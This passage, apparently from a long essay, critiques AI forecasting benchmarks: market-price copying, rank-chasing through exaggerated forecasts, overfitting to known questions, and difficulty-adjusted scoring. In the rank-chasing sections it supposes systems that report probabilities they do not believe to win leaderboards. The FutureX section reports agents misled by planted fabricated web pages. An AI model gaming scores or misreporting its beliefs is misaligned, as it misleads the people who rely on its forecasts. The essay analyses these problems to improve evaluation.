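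The case against GPT-4.5 was strong partly because the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model itself and knew that the price was in the prompt. But outside teams upload only their forecasts. According to *The copier line*, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlate above 0.95 with the market price, and nine correlate above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the board, red-lizard, is within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. The team hasn't published its prompts, so nobody else knows whether red-lizard copied the price it was shown, looked up a newer one, or reached similar numbers independently.

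Forecasters can also come close to the market price on many of these questions without seeing it, because about half have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the market price for a Mars landing is 1%, most competent forecasters will say something close to 1% on their own.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices on all 90 of their market questions, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the copier therefore shows that they improved on the price, but not how well they would have done without it.

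The same is true of Cassi. The Institute describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models forecast before another model combines their reasoning. An earlier Cassi entry, which Kučinskas and colleagues list among the leaders in early 2026, was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj". The name suggests an adjustment involving crowd forecasts, though a file name is weak evidence. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the Institute's July claim that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently. The complaint is fair, but Cassi scores 5.67 points above a pure copier, so copying the shown price cannot fully explain its score.

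AI systems have also done well in Metaculus' bot tournaments, where the prompt gives them no crowd forecast to copy. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 season, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots may still have found prices for related events.

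de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' Summer Cup in August, including first place. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best humans. The Cup is weaker evidence of independence if its bots could see the crowd's forecast, since a crowd average usually beats most of the people in it.

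### The Financial Times test on interest rates

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a good place to look for this kind of dependence, because traders bet on them constantly and anyone can look up the odds. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on decisions since November 2024, using a backtest that controlled for the models' knowledge cutoffs. Good Judgment quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the AI had no edge over the market but "at least does not perform worse".

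The AI's explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and CME FedWatch as its starting points. FedWatch turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change. The AI could use market prices without anyone putting them in the prompt. A model's written reasoning does not always reliably describe how it reached an answer, but in this case it fits the scores.

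Superforecasters did better than the market before the September 2025 cut. They were at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% before it converged. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes the newspaper's earlier finding that they also did better than the market in 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025.

The sample is small, since the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year. Forecasting a cut at 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by just 0.0064 if the cut happens, and worsens it by about 0.15 if the Fed holds rates. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result, also chose which passages to quote. Its claim that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist an overreaction in the market goes beyond what the test showed. The test found only that one system did not beat the market. Another system,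 or the same one with better instructions, might learn when to disagree with it.

### Using the price is good forecasting

Copying the market price is arguably legitimate. The price combines the knowledge of many people, some of whom have money at stake, and a forecaster who disregards it ignores good evidence. Superforecasters consult prices. Someone who wants to know the chance of a rate cut does not care whether the AI worked it out from inflation figures or read it on Polymarket, as long as the number is accurate.

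This is a good defence of the forecasters, and it explains why the tournament board allows any method. It also counts against most of the models, because using a price well includes knowing when not to change it, and the baseline models made it worse. But it doesn't justify the usual interpretation of the score. People can already get the market price for free, so a system that reproduces it is useful mainly where there is no market, and its score on market questions is weak evidence of how it will do there. For example, a company that wants forecasts of its own product's sales has no Polymarket price to give the system.

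The Vaticinus preprint similarly argues that the Brier score is the right measure for someone who wants the most accurate probabilities, but that someone who already has the market price should measure how much the forecast adds to it.

### Hiding the price, subtracting it, or avoiding markets

ForecastBench hides the market price from models on its baseline leaderboard, which raised the measured rate of progress. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving on market questions by 0.036 Brier points a year on that leaderboard, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. Copying the price had given older models good scores on the tournament leaderboard, leaving newer models less room to show improvement.

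But this works only when the models cannot search, and the systems people use can. Bastani and colleagues expect that capable models may look for prediction markets without being told to. A benchmark could forbid such searches, but ForecastBench cannot check how an outside team produced the forecasts it uploads. According to *The copier line*, the Institute plans to retire the baseline board.

Another option is to let every system see the price and score only the improvement on it. A score of zero then means matching the market's accuracy, but the ranking does not change. If all systems answer the same questions, subtracting the market's Brier score lowers every score by the same amount. The Vaticinus preprint confirmed this in all 25 rounds. In July 2024 the market scored 0.069 and beat all 130 model configurations. Ranking by "gain over the market" was supposed to reward independent information,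 but it would have put the most successful copier first, GPT-4o at 0.100. That configuration had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15.

The preprint's own measure of added information does separate the two, but it is still too noisy to rank individual systems. When the researchers split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The measure can compare large groups, such as models and superforecasters.

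The gain over the market also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests forecasting agents at different stages of a market's life, found that seven of ten models beat the price when it was close to 50%. Models did worst when the price was near 0% or 100%, partly because of how forecasts are scored. A price of 50% always scores 0.25, so a little information is enough to beat it. At a price of 95%, if the event happens, a forecaster who says 100% gains only 0.0025, while a cautious one who says 85% loses 0.02. A benchmark could therefore make AI systems look better against the market by including more questions priced near 50%. *The copier line* checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from a favourable mix of questions, and found that correcting for it would slightly increase their lead.

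The simplest way to stop a system from copying a price is to ask questions that have no market. Most of ForecastBench's dataset questions have none, and neither do many automatically written ones, like FutureSearch's question about Venezuelan sanctions. But some dataset questions are about share prices or expected inflation, where traders' expectations are public in other forms, and a system can often find a market on a closely related event. Good Judgment objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered with little more than a sports database.

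Using questions without a market also removes a free and very strong baseline. If a system scores 0.13 on such questions, the tester cannot tell whether that is excellent or poor without a human baseline, and good human forecasters are expensive. Still, a hundred of these questions are more useful for testing whether a system can forecast by itself than thousands on which it could have looked up the market price.

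## Chasing rank and tuning to known questions

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But most entrants in a benchmark want to come first, and they can sometimes improve their chance of winning by reporting probabilities they don't believe, even though this worsens their expected score.

### Betting everything on one election

Suppose a benchmark asks ten questions in September about next year's policies, and all ten answers depend on a November election that two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25 whoever wins. Another forecaster picks a candidate and answers 0% or 100% on each question, as if that candidate had won. She scores 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. Her average is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but she comes first half the time. If she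 can enter two systems, she can back a different candidate with each, and one of them is certain to get a perfect score.

Beating a single honest rival takes a much less extreme forecast. A forecaster who leans only slightly, to 51% and 49%, scores 0.2401 when she is right and 0.2601 when she is wrong, and still wins half the time. Extreme answers help when other entrants lean too, because the most extreme of those who guessed right comes first.

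Paleka and colleagues make this argument about the 2024 US election. That September, a system could have been asked whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. An honest forecast would average the chances under each possible president, but a system built to top the leaderboard would assume the same election winner on every question.

The bet also works when the questions are less closely linked. In Paleka and colleagues' example, a hidden coin flip decides whether every later event has a chance of 2/3 or of 1/3. They use the logarithmic score, but the Brier scores given here produce the same order. The honest forecaster says 1/2 and scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 2/3 expects 0.222 if the chance is 2/3 and 0.333 if it is 1/3, for a worse average of 0.278. But if another forecaster always says 1/3, one of these two will almost certainly beat the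 honest forecaster, given enough questions.

People do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They don't know whether language models do it too, and suspect that current models may be too inconsistent to stick to one bet. It can also happen unintentionally. If twenty systems enter and some happen to lean towards each party, a system that leaned towards the winner will probably rank first, and its developers may sincerely believe that it forecasts best.

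### When to exaggerate and when to play safe

Ranking forecasters gives them an incentive to misreport their beliefs, even when there is only one question. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

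Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, had already shown that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically push her probabilities towards 0 or 1. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by the data science site Kaggle modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, complained that Metaculus tournaments rewarded the same kind of distortion, because money went to the top few places.

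A forecaster who is already ahead should submit more cautious probabilities. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading his mathematics department's World Cup tournament with a few matches left. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers'. His closest rival, the head of department, had been submitting the bookmakers' odds all along.

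Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that more questions do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster knows the likelier outcome of each event and that it has a 90% chance, while her rivals answer 50% to everything. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them as long as more than 70% of the events go the likelier way. Saying 70% instead worsens her expected score from 0.09 to 0.13, but lets her win as long as more than 60% of the events go that way, so she is less likely to lose through bad luck.

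The proof holds for any large number of questions, but the benefit is tiny. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time. The bigger worry for a benchmark is that weaker entrants will exaggerate, since they have little to lose.

### The luckiest of a hundred

Even if everybody is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be the best forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The best forecaster knew every true probability, and the worst was off by 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best never won.

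To see why, suppose all 100 events are coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 0.25. Somebody who randomly answers 40% or 60% on each event has a worse expected score, 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster by luck. When dozens of people make errors like this, some will be lucky. The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers, so their scores vary much less from one another.

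The result is sensitive to Aldous' assumptions. When he made even the best forecasters fairly inaccurate, the better ones won more often. He also assumed that forecasters' errors are independent, but people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers.

A rough calculation with assumed inputs shows how much luck could matter on an AI leaderboard. Suppose 100 equally good systems answer the same 250 independent questions, and on each question a system's Brier score differs from the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of a system's average score is then 0.15/√250, or about 0.0095. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the top system would appear about 0.024 better than it is. That is more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters led the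 best AI systems in early 2026. Such luck is also why the test of 527 ForecastBench entries against the market needed a correction for the number of entries.

Related questions make this worse. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that a block of questions that always resolve together counts as one question. If the 250 questions form blocks of five, and each system gives the same answer throughout a block, there are effectively 50 questions, and the top system's apparent advantage grows to about 0.053.

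Two things reduce the effect of luck on a real leaderboard. Many entries are variants of the same few models, so there are fewer than 100 independent chances to be lucky. Systems also differ in skill, and if one is far ahead, it will probably win however lucky the others are.

### Tuning against a fixed set

A developer can produce the same effect alone. She changes a prompt, adds a search tool or reweights an ensemble, scores the result on her 250 test questions, and keeps the change if the score improves. After a hundred trials, her best version will look better than the original even if no change helped. This is overfitting, because she has picked the version that happened to suit those questions. The gain is smaller than among a hundred separate entrants, since versions of one system give similar forecasts. It is about 0.008 if their scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.05 per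 question instead of 0.15. The developer will report this gain as progress, but it will disappear on new questions.

Liang (2026) is unusually open about this kind of reuse in *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation*, which follows a football forecasting system through four versions. V1 is a statistical model. V2 adjusts the expected goals using a language model's ratings of the teams. In V3, the language model simulates the match goal by goal to choose among likely scores, and V4 adds rules about when the scoring stops.

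V2's forecasts of win, draw or loss improved by 0.14% on a logarithmic score over 320 matches, but got worse by 0.24% on the last 99 of those matches. Liang concluded that the gain was unstable and redesigned the system.

V4 was tested on the first 150 matches of the 2025–26 Premier League season, but Liang had used the first 100 to design it. Subtracting the results for those 100 from the published totals gives the results for the next 50, so the two sets can be compared.

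| Correct forecasts | V3, first 100 | V4, first 100 | V3, next 50 | V4, next 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score, first choice | 13 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Exact score, among three choices | 29 | 32 | 16 | 14 |
| Win, draw or loss, from first choice | 47 | 49 | 24 | 26 |

If V4 were merely overfitted, its lead over V3 should shrink on the later matches. On the three-choice measure, V4 goes from three ahead to two behind, but its lead on the first choice grows. The numbers are too small for either change to mean much. Liang describes all 150 matches as a development benchmark and says that only a future season could provide a clean test, partly because the language model might have memorized the results.

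Tuning prompts may also help less than developers hope. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve better forecasting prompts automatically, but this barely changed the model's performance. If changing the prompt hardly affects the forecasts, tuning it can't cause much overfitting either. Search tools and ensembles change forecasts more, so they leave more room for both real improvement and overfitting.

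Evidence from outside forecasting suggests that tuning a system on one set of problems can make it worse at others. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines automatic tuning of a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model. The researchers tested a harness tuned for text classification on datasets unlike those used in tuning. On two of these, the tuned system solved slightly more problems on the first attempt than the untuned one. But with 64 attempts per problem, it solved fewer on every new dataset.

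### Learning the question generator

New questions prevent a developer from tuning to particular answers, but not from tuning to the kind of question. ForecastBench's question templates are public. They include whether a country will have more than ten times its usual number of riots or battles, and whether a vaccine for a particular disease will exist by a given date. The conflict template adds one to the usual number so that a few events in a quiet country aren't enough to exceed the threshold. A system could do well on these questions by learning that conflict seldom rises tenfold and that vaccines take years to develop.

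These are facts about the world that a good human forecaster would use too. The system has learned something, but its score on such questions is weak evidence that it can forecast an election. Other patterns come only from the question generator, such as the odd wording that let Paleka and colleagues' small model answer news-based questions without any news. Those patterns stop helping once somebody else writes the questions.

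The share of questions that resolve Yes can reflect both how the world works and how the questions were written. On FutureSearch's questions from late 2025, the models' forecasts were 8 to 13 percentage points too high on average. Removing a constant bias of *b* improves the Brier score by *b*², so a system that had learned to correct for this would have improved its score by roughly 0.006 to 0.017. If so few of the events happened because institutions are slow everywhere, the correction would also help on other question sets. But if it was because of how FutureSearch's agents write questions, the same correction would worsen the system's score by the same amount on a set where its forecasts had been right on average.

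*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on a stream of generated questions. Every evening, a program collects events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. It then filters about 2,000 candidates down to 500. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. The next evening, the program looks up the answers and gives each attempt a reward equal to minus its Brier score. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

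Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, then tested the original and eight daily versions of each on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and Brier scores and calibration improved. The gains appeared in most subject areas, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the models had improved at gathering information and reasoning in general.

The evidence for that is incomplete. The models forecast before the outcomes were known, so they had not memorised the answers. But the test questions apparently came from the same pipeline as the training questions, and a model could improve across many subjects by learning how often each template resolves Yes. For instance, a question asking whether the temperature will fall within a two-degree band usually resolves No. The models could also have learned to look up betting odds, which Han and colleagues left accessible.

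A further test, run on five consecutive days, used questions with up to 26 options and questions that required a numerical answer. All three models did better after training, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. This is good evidence that they had learned more than how to answer yes/no questions. It is still unclear whether they would improve on questions from other websites, because Han and colleagues report no test on sources left out of training.

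The program also discards any question whose answer it cannot find the next evening. Over five days, it discarded 36% of questions for this reason, some of them about events that had been postponed or cancelled. A model trained on the remaining questions gets little practice with delays, which matter a lot in longer forecasts.

### Held-out sources and fixed versions

The most direct check on template learning is to hold out whole sources from training. A random split would put questions about Dallas temperatures in both the training and test sets. If the tester instead keeps every weather question out of training, any gain on weather questions must come from something more general. Sources differ in difficulty, so she should compare the trained system with its untrained version on each one. This works well for a developer who controls the training. The organisers of a public benchmark don't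 know what outside teams trained on, so they can only add unexpected sources, each of which helps until developers start tuning to it.

Limiting entries helps only modestly. Under the assumptions above, cutting the field from 100 systems to 10 reduces the top system's luck from 0.024 to 0.015, whereas quadrupling the number of questions halves it. A limit does stop one team from backing both candidates in an election, provided the team can't enter under two names, but a developer can still try a hundred versions in private against old questions.

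Requiring entrants to commit to one version before scoring deals with that problem. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Kalmath, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) uses this design to test how well language models tune other systems. The tuning model gets a fixed number of trial runs and must nominate one final version, which is scored on test data the model could not access while tuning. The benchmark keeps the candidate versions for later inspection. A forecasting benchmark could similarly ask each team to name its main entry before a round and consider only those entries when choosing the winner.

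With only one round, a forecaster can still gamble on the election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with different forecasting dates as well as different deadlines, so that any one election matters in only one period. Over four such periods, a forecaster who bets everything on one side of a 50-50 election each time beats the honest forecaster only by being right all four times, which has a 1 in 16 chance. A forecaster who puts 75% on one side each time can be wrong once and still win, which raises the chance to 5 in 16. Both chances are well below one half, but four separate periods may take years, and developers replace their models much faster than that.

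### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest forecasting strictly better than every other strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners, but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as honest ones.

Their solution is a lottery. Let *R* be 1 minus the Brier score on a question. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

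1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own *R* − average *R* of the others).

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with her score, so the report that gives the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who says 90% expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports honestly and 48.5% if she exaggerates to 100%.

Those figures also show that skill barely affects who wins, which is a drawback of the formula. It never gives anyone more than a 2/*n* chance, so in a field of 100 the best forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance then approaches 100% as questions are added, but this is guaranteed only if the questions are independent, and those in the election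 example are not.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proposed a method that needs far fewer questions when there are many forecasters, but ensures only approximately honest forecasts. The 2023 paper on correlated events extends it to related questions, but if they come in blocks of five, the method needs 25 times as many. Even with independent questions, its formula requires about 13 million to guarantee, with 95% probability, a winner within 0.017 of the best of 100 forecasters. This worst-case guarantee is surely much stricter than a real contest needs, but it is little help to a benchmark with 500 questions a round.

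Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method. Organisers want the same forecasts to always produce the same winner. On a public leaderboard, the main prize is also publicity for the top system, and few readers would trust a ranking decided partly by chance. Where there is prize money, paying everyone in proportion to their score would restore the incentive to be honest, but the top system would still get the publicity.

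Srinivasan and colleagues suggest reducing the luck instead, by scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants rather than against the outcome. Somebody who sensibly gave a 6% chance to an event with a 5% chance would then lose almost no points if it happened. In tests on two past tournaments, one of them with 1,683 people and 50 questions, the new scores predicted people's ordinary scores on held-out questions better than ordinary scores did. Past data can't show whether entrants would be more honest under the new rule. The rule could backfire on an AI leaderboard where the most accurate entries follow the same market price, because an entrant who copied the price would score very well and one who rightly disagreed with it would lose points.

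## Adjusting for and varying question difficulty

New questions stop developers from tuning to old answers, but systems tested in different months then answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores may depend more on the questions than on the systems. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation in scores on ForecastBench to the questions. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models the same briefings on 40 Manifold questions. The question explained 85.2% of the variation in scores, and the model 0.5%. On 40 ForecastBench questions, the shares were 77% and 3.2%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, and including a very bad model would have raised it, but the questions clearly matter far more than the models.

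Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The market price has a Brier score of 0.176 on the questions in *ForecastGym* (2026) and about 0.077 on ForecastBench's market questions, so a system that copied the price would look more than twice as bad on ForecastGym.

If forecasters can choose their questions, raw scores also reward them for avoiding uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, she should skip everything between 10% and 90%.

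### The two-way model

The usual correction assumes that each score is the sum of three parts:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise.

The question effect is the question's difficulty. A program estimates all the effects together from the full table of scores. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average of their Brier scores after subtracting each question's difficulty.

Suppose system A scores 0.08 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.05, and system B scores 0.19 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.20. A's raw score is much better. Subtracting the average difficulty gives A an adjusted score of 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03 and B an adjusted score of 0.19 − 0.20 = −0.01, so B is better by 0.04.

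If A and B share no questions, the program can compare them only through other systems. Suppose system C answered both sets and scored 0.07 on A's questions and 0.22 on B's. A did 0.01 worse than C, and B did 0.03 better than C, so B is again ahead of A by 0.04.

This works only if C was equally good both times. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, so C would probably do worse on the later set even if those questions were no harder. The two-way model would then overestimate the difficulty of the later questions, and so overestimate B's skill. *The copier line* mentions that ForecastBench stops using a language model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, presumably for this reason.

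Over longer gaps, such as the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, the comparison relies on a chain of linking models, and each link adds error. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute warned that its extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable.

### Using the market's error as the difficulty

ForecastBench uses the two-way model for dataset questions. For market questions on the tournament board, it instead measures difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the due date. A price of 5%, for example, gives a difficulty of 0.9025 if the event happened and 0.0025 if it didn't.

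Difficulty here means how much the outcome surprised the market, so nobody knows it in advance. Adjusting for it removes much of the luck from the score. If a forecaster said 6% and the event happens, her raw score is a very poor 0.8836, but her adjusted score is −0.0189, slightly better than the market's score of zero.

Measuring a question's difficulty by the market's error also requires no linking models, and the result does not depend on who else enters. *The copier line* compared the difficulty values that ForecastBench published on five consecutive days in August 2026. None of the 2,987 values for market questions changed on the tournament board, but all of them changed on the baseline board, where the two-way model estimates them.

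The Institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters, whose true ranking it knew, in a technical report called *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. *The copier line* gives the rank correlation between each scoring method and the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
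| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Some of the simulations deliberately used questions whose difficulty for the market differed from their difficulty for the forecasters, so the test did not entirely favor the method. The results are good evidence that adjusting for difficulty is better than not adjusting, but the exact figures depend on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones.

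### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares forecasters with each other on every question, so it doesn't need to estimate difficulty. Its peer score takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. If three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, they score about −22, +1 and +21. A hard question lowers everybody's logarithm, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of difficulty.

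But a peer score depends on the competition. The forecaster who said 80% would get −12 if her only rival had said 90%. A bot can therefore fall from one season to the next just because better bots have joined. To avoid this, Metaculus' model leaderboard fixes the skill level of one model, GPT-4o, at zero.

Metaculus also has a baseline score, which compares a forecaster with someone who spreads the probability evenly over the possible answers. It doesn't adjust for question difficulty. Williams, answering a critic on Metaculus' behalf, conceded that someone who always copied the crowd would get a high baseline score. He mentioned the idea of a peer leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the site reveals the crowd's.

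A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two entrants. Metaculus uses it to compare its team of professionals with its team of top bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points in the summer 2026 season, which means they gave actual outcomes a probability roughly 0.26% higher in relative terms than the bots did, for example 50.13% instead of 50%.

Murphy recommends comparing AI systems the same way, using only questions that both answered. Results from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025 illustrate why. The table gives the Brier Index on about 100 market questions per round. BLF is Murphy's own system, which he ran as a backtest.

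| Forecaster | 26 October | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| BLF | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| Cassi | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | did not enter |
| Foresight-32B | did not enter | 81.0 |
| Crowd price | 81.4 | 81.6 |

Foresight's raw score is 1.5 points better than Grok's, but they entered different rounds. Grok looks better when each is compared with BLF on the same questions (1.9 points behind, versus 5.7 for Foresight), but Foresight looks better when each is compared with the crowd price (0.6 points behind, versus 1.9 for Grok).

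The two comparisons disagree because BLF and Cassi did much better in the second round, while the crowd price's performance hardly changed. Perhaps the November questions were easier for AI systems but not for the crowd. The disagreement may also be due to chance, since BLF's lead over the crowd price in that round was not statistically significant. No adjustment can reliably rank Grok and Foresight with so little data.

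### When fixed forecasts get a new score

The superforecasters' forecasts on ForecastBench have not changed since July 2024, but their published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August.

The fall comes from *C*, the market's average Brier score, which ForecastBench adds to every adjusted score. *C* rose 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077, as harder questions resolved, while the superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

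This can't change the ranking on any given day, because every system gets the same *C*, but it badly distorts comparisons over time. In April Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the top AI system had 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Undoing the conversion shows that the humans' adjusted score stayed the same while the best AI's improved from about +0.002 to −0.022. The published figures instead make it look as if AI improved by less than a point and the humans became much worse.

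The gaps between forecasters' Index scores also change, because the Index takes a square root, which stretches differences between low Brier scores and compresses differences between high ones. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price shrank from 3.99 Index points to 3.34, although their adjusted lead was the same on both dates. *The copier line* recommends quoting the adjusted score, which avoids the problem, as would holding *C* fixed.

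### Difficulty is not the same for everyone

The two-way model assumes that a hard question worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount. This is false for a forecaster who always says 50%, because she scores 0.25 on every question. Her adjusted score is +0.20 on questions with a difficulty of 0.05 and +0.05 on questions with a difficulty of 0.20, so she can improve it by 0.15 just by entering a harder round.

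Real systems are a bit like this. *The copier line* calculates that when the market's error on a question is higher by 0.10, the average system's Brier score is higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full error therefore gives systems too much credit on hard questions. Part of this effect comes from caution, because a system that forecasts 15% when the market is at 5% has a smaller error than the market if the event happens.

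Sorting questions by the market price gives a cleaner test because the price is known before the outcome. The average system's margin against the market was still 0.035 better on questions where the price was least certain than on those where it was most certain. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013.

In the example of A and B, suppose B's questions all had prices near 50% and A's had prices near 0 or 100%. By these figures, if both are average systems, 0.035 of B's 0.04 lead could come from the questions. If both are strong, most of the lead would remain after adjusting for the questions. A benchmark can reduce the problem by giving every system a similar mix of certain and uncertain questions, which is much easier than finding the right correction afterwards.

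### FutureX and its four levels

Some benchmarks vary difficulty deliberately. FutureX, a live benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, releases a new set of questions every week at four levels. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) gives the levels and their weights in the overall score:

| Level | Type of question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one answer from a few options | 10% |
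| 2 | Find several correct answers after a wide search | 20% |
| 3 | Open-ended, about something that changes little | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about something volatile | 40% |

A ten-point improvement on level 4 adds four points to the total, while the same improvement on level 1 adds one. This keeps easy questions from dominating the score, but it also makes the total noisy. If only ten level-4 questions resolve in a week, each is worth four points of the total.

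The levels also mix difficulty with answer format. Random guessing gets half of two-option questions right on average but almost no open-ended ones, so lower scores on level 4 do not prove that its questions take more skill.

The mix of questions changes from week to week, so *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) mainly compares ranks within each week. Its system, FutureGPTv1, had the best average rank of three systems over four rounds in April and May 2026. FutureX's own eight-week leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses against other systems. Under this model, a system of strength *s* beats one of strength *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*). A hard week affects both systems, so it does not count against either. Agent systems must take part in at least three of the eight weeks to appear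 on the leaderboard.

A single FutureX total also hides which abilities a system has. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that entered three rounds in September 2026. The paper's main comparison uses only levels 1 and 2, which carry 30% of the official weight, because the paper is about forecasting probabilities.

Zeng and colleagues also tested agents with fabricated web pages and found that the agents were vulnerable to them. False pages make a question harder without making the event less predictable, since a forecaster who checks her sources can still do well. The test therefore helps measure whether an agent can judge evidence, which ordinary questions may not test if most of the pages an agent finds are accurate.

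### Longer horizons

Forecasting further ahead is usually harder, but not always. In July, it is easier to say whether northern France will be colder in January than whether it will be colder next week.

Long horizons also make it hard to tell whether the forecasters are worse or the events are less predictable. A commenter on the forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plotted the Metaculus crowd's Brier score by the time left until resolution, using up to 101 forecasts per question. The commenter also gave the expected score for a perfectly calibrated crowd, which is *f*(1 − *f*) for a forecast *f*. If the crowd forecasts 20% on many questions, its probabilities are about right if it scores 0.16, but it is either badly calibrated or unlucky if it scores 0.20.

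Even this comparison can't separate ignorance from randomness, because a crowd can be perfectly calibrated and still know little about which events will happen.

Difficulty also depends on the type of event. In the Freeciv benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that a civilisation's technologies were more predictable than its treasury or number of cities, which wars and other disruptions can change quickly. So a benchmark that adds long-range questions should vary the horizon within each type of question. Otherwise it may compare near-term elections with long-range economic statistics.

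Long-range questions are the hardest to include because the tester has to wait for them to resolve. Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasting sites already favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and that keeping only questions that resolve in time can skew the selection further.

### Asking for numbers

The difficulty of a yes/no question about a quantity depends on its threshold. Whether a share price will rise by 1% may be close to a coin flip, but it almost certainly won't rise by 50%. Asking for a full probability distribution removes the need to choose a threshold.

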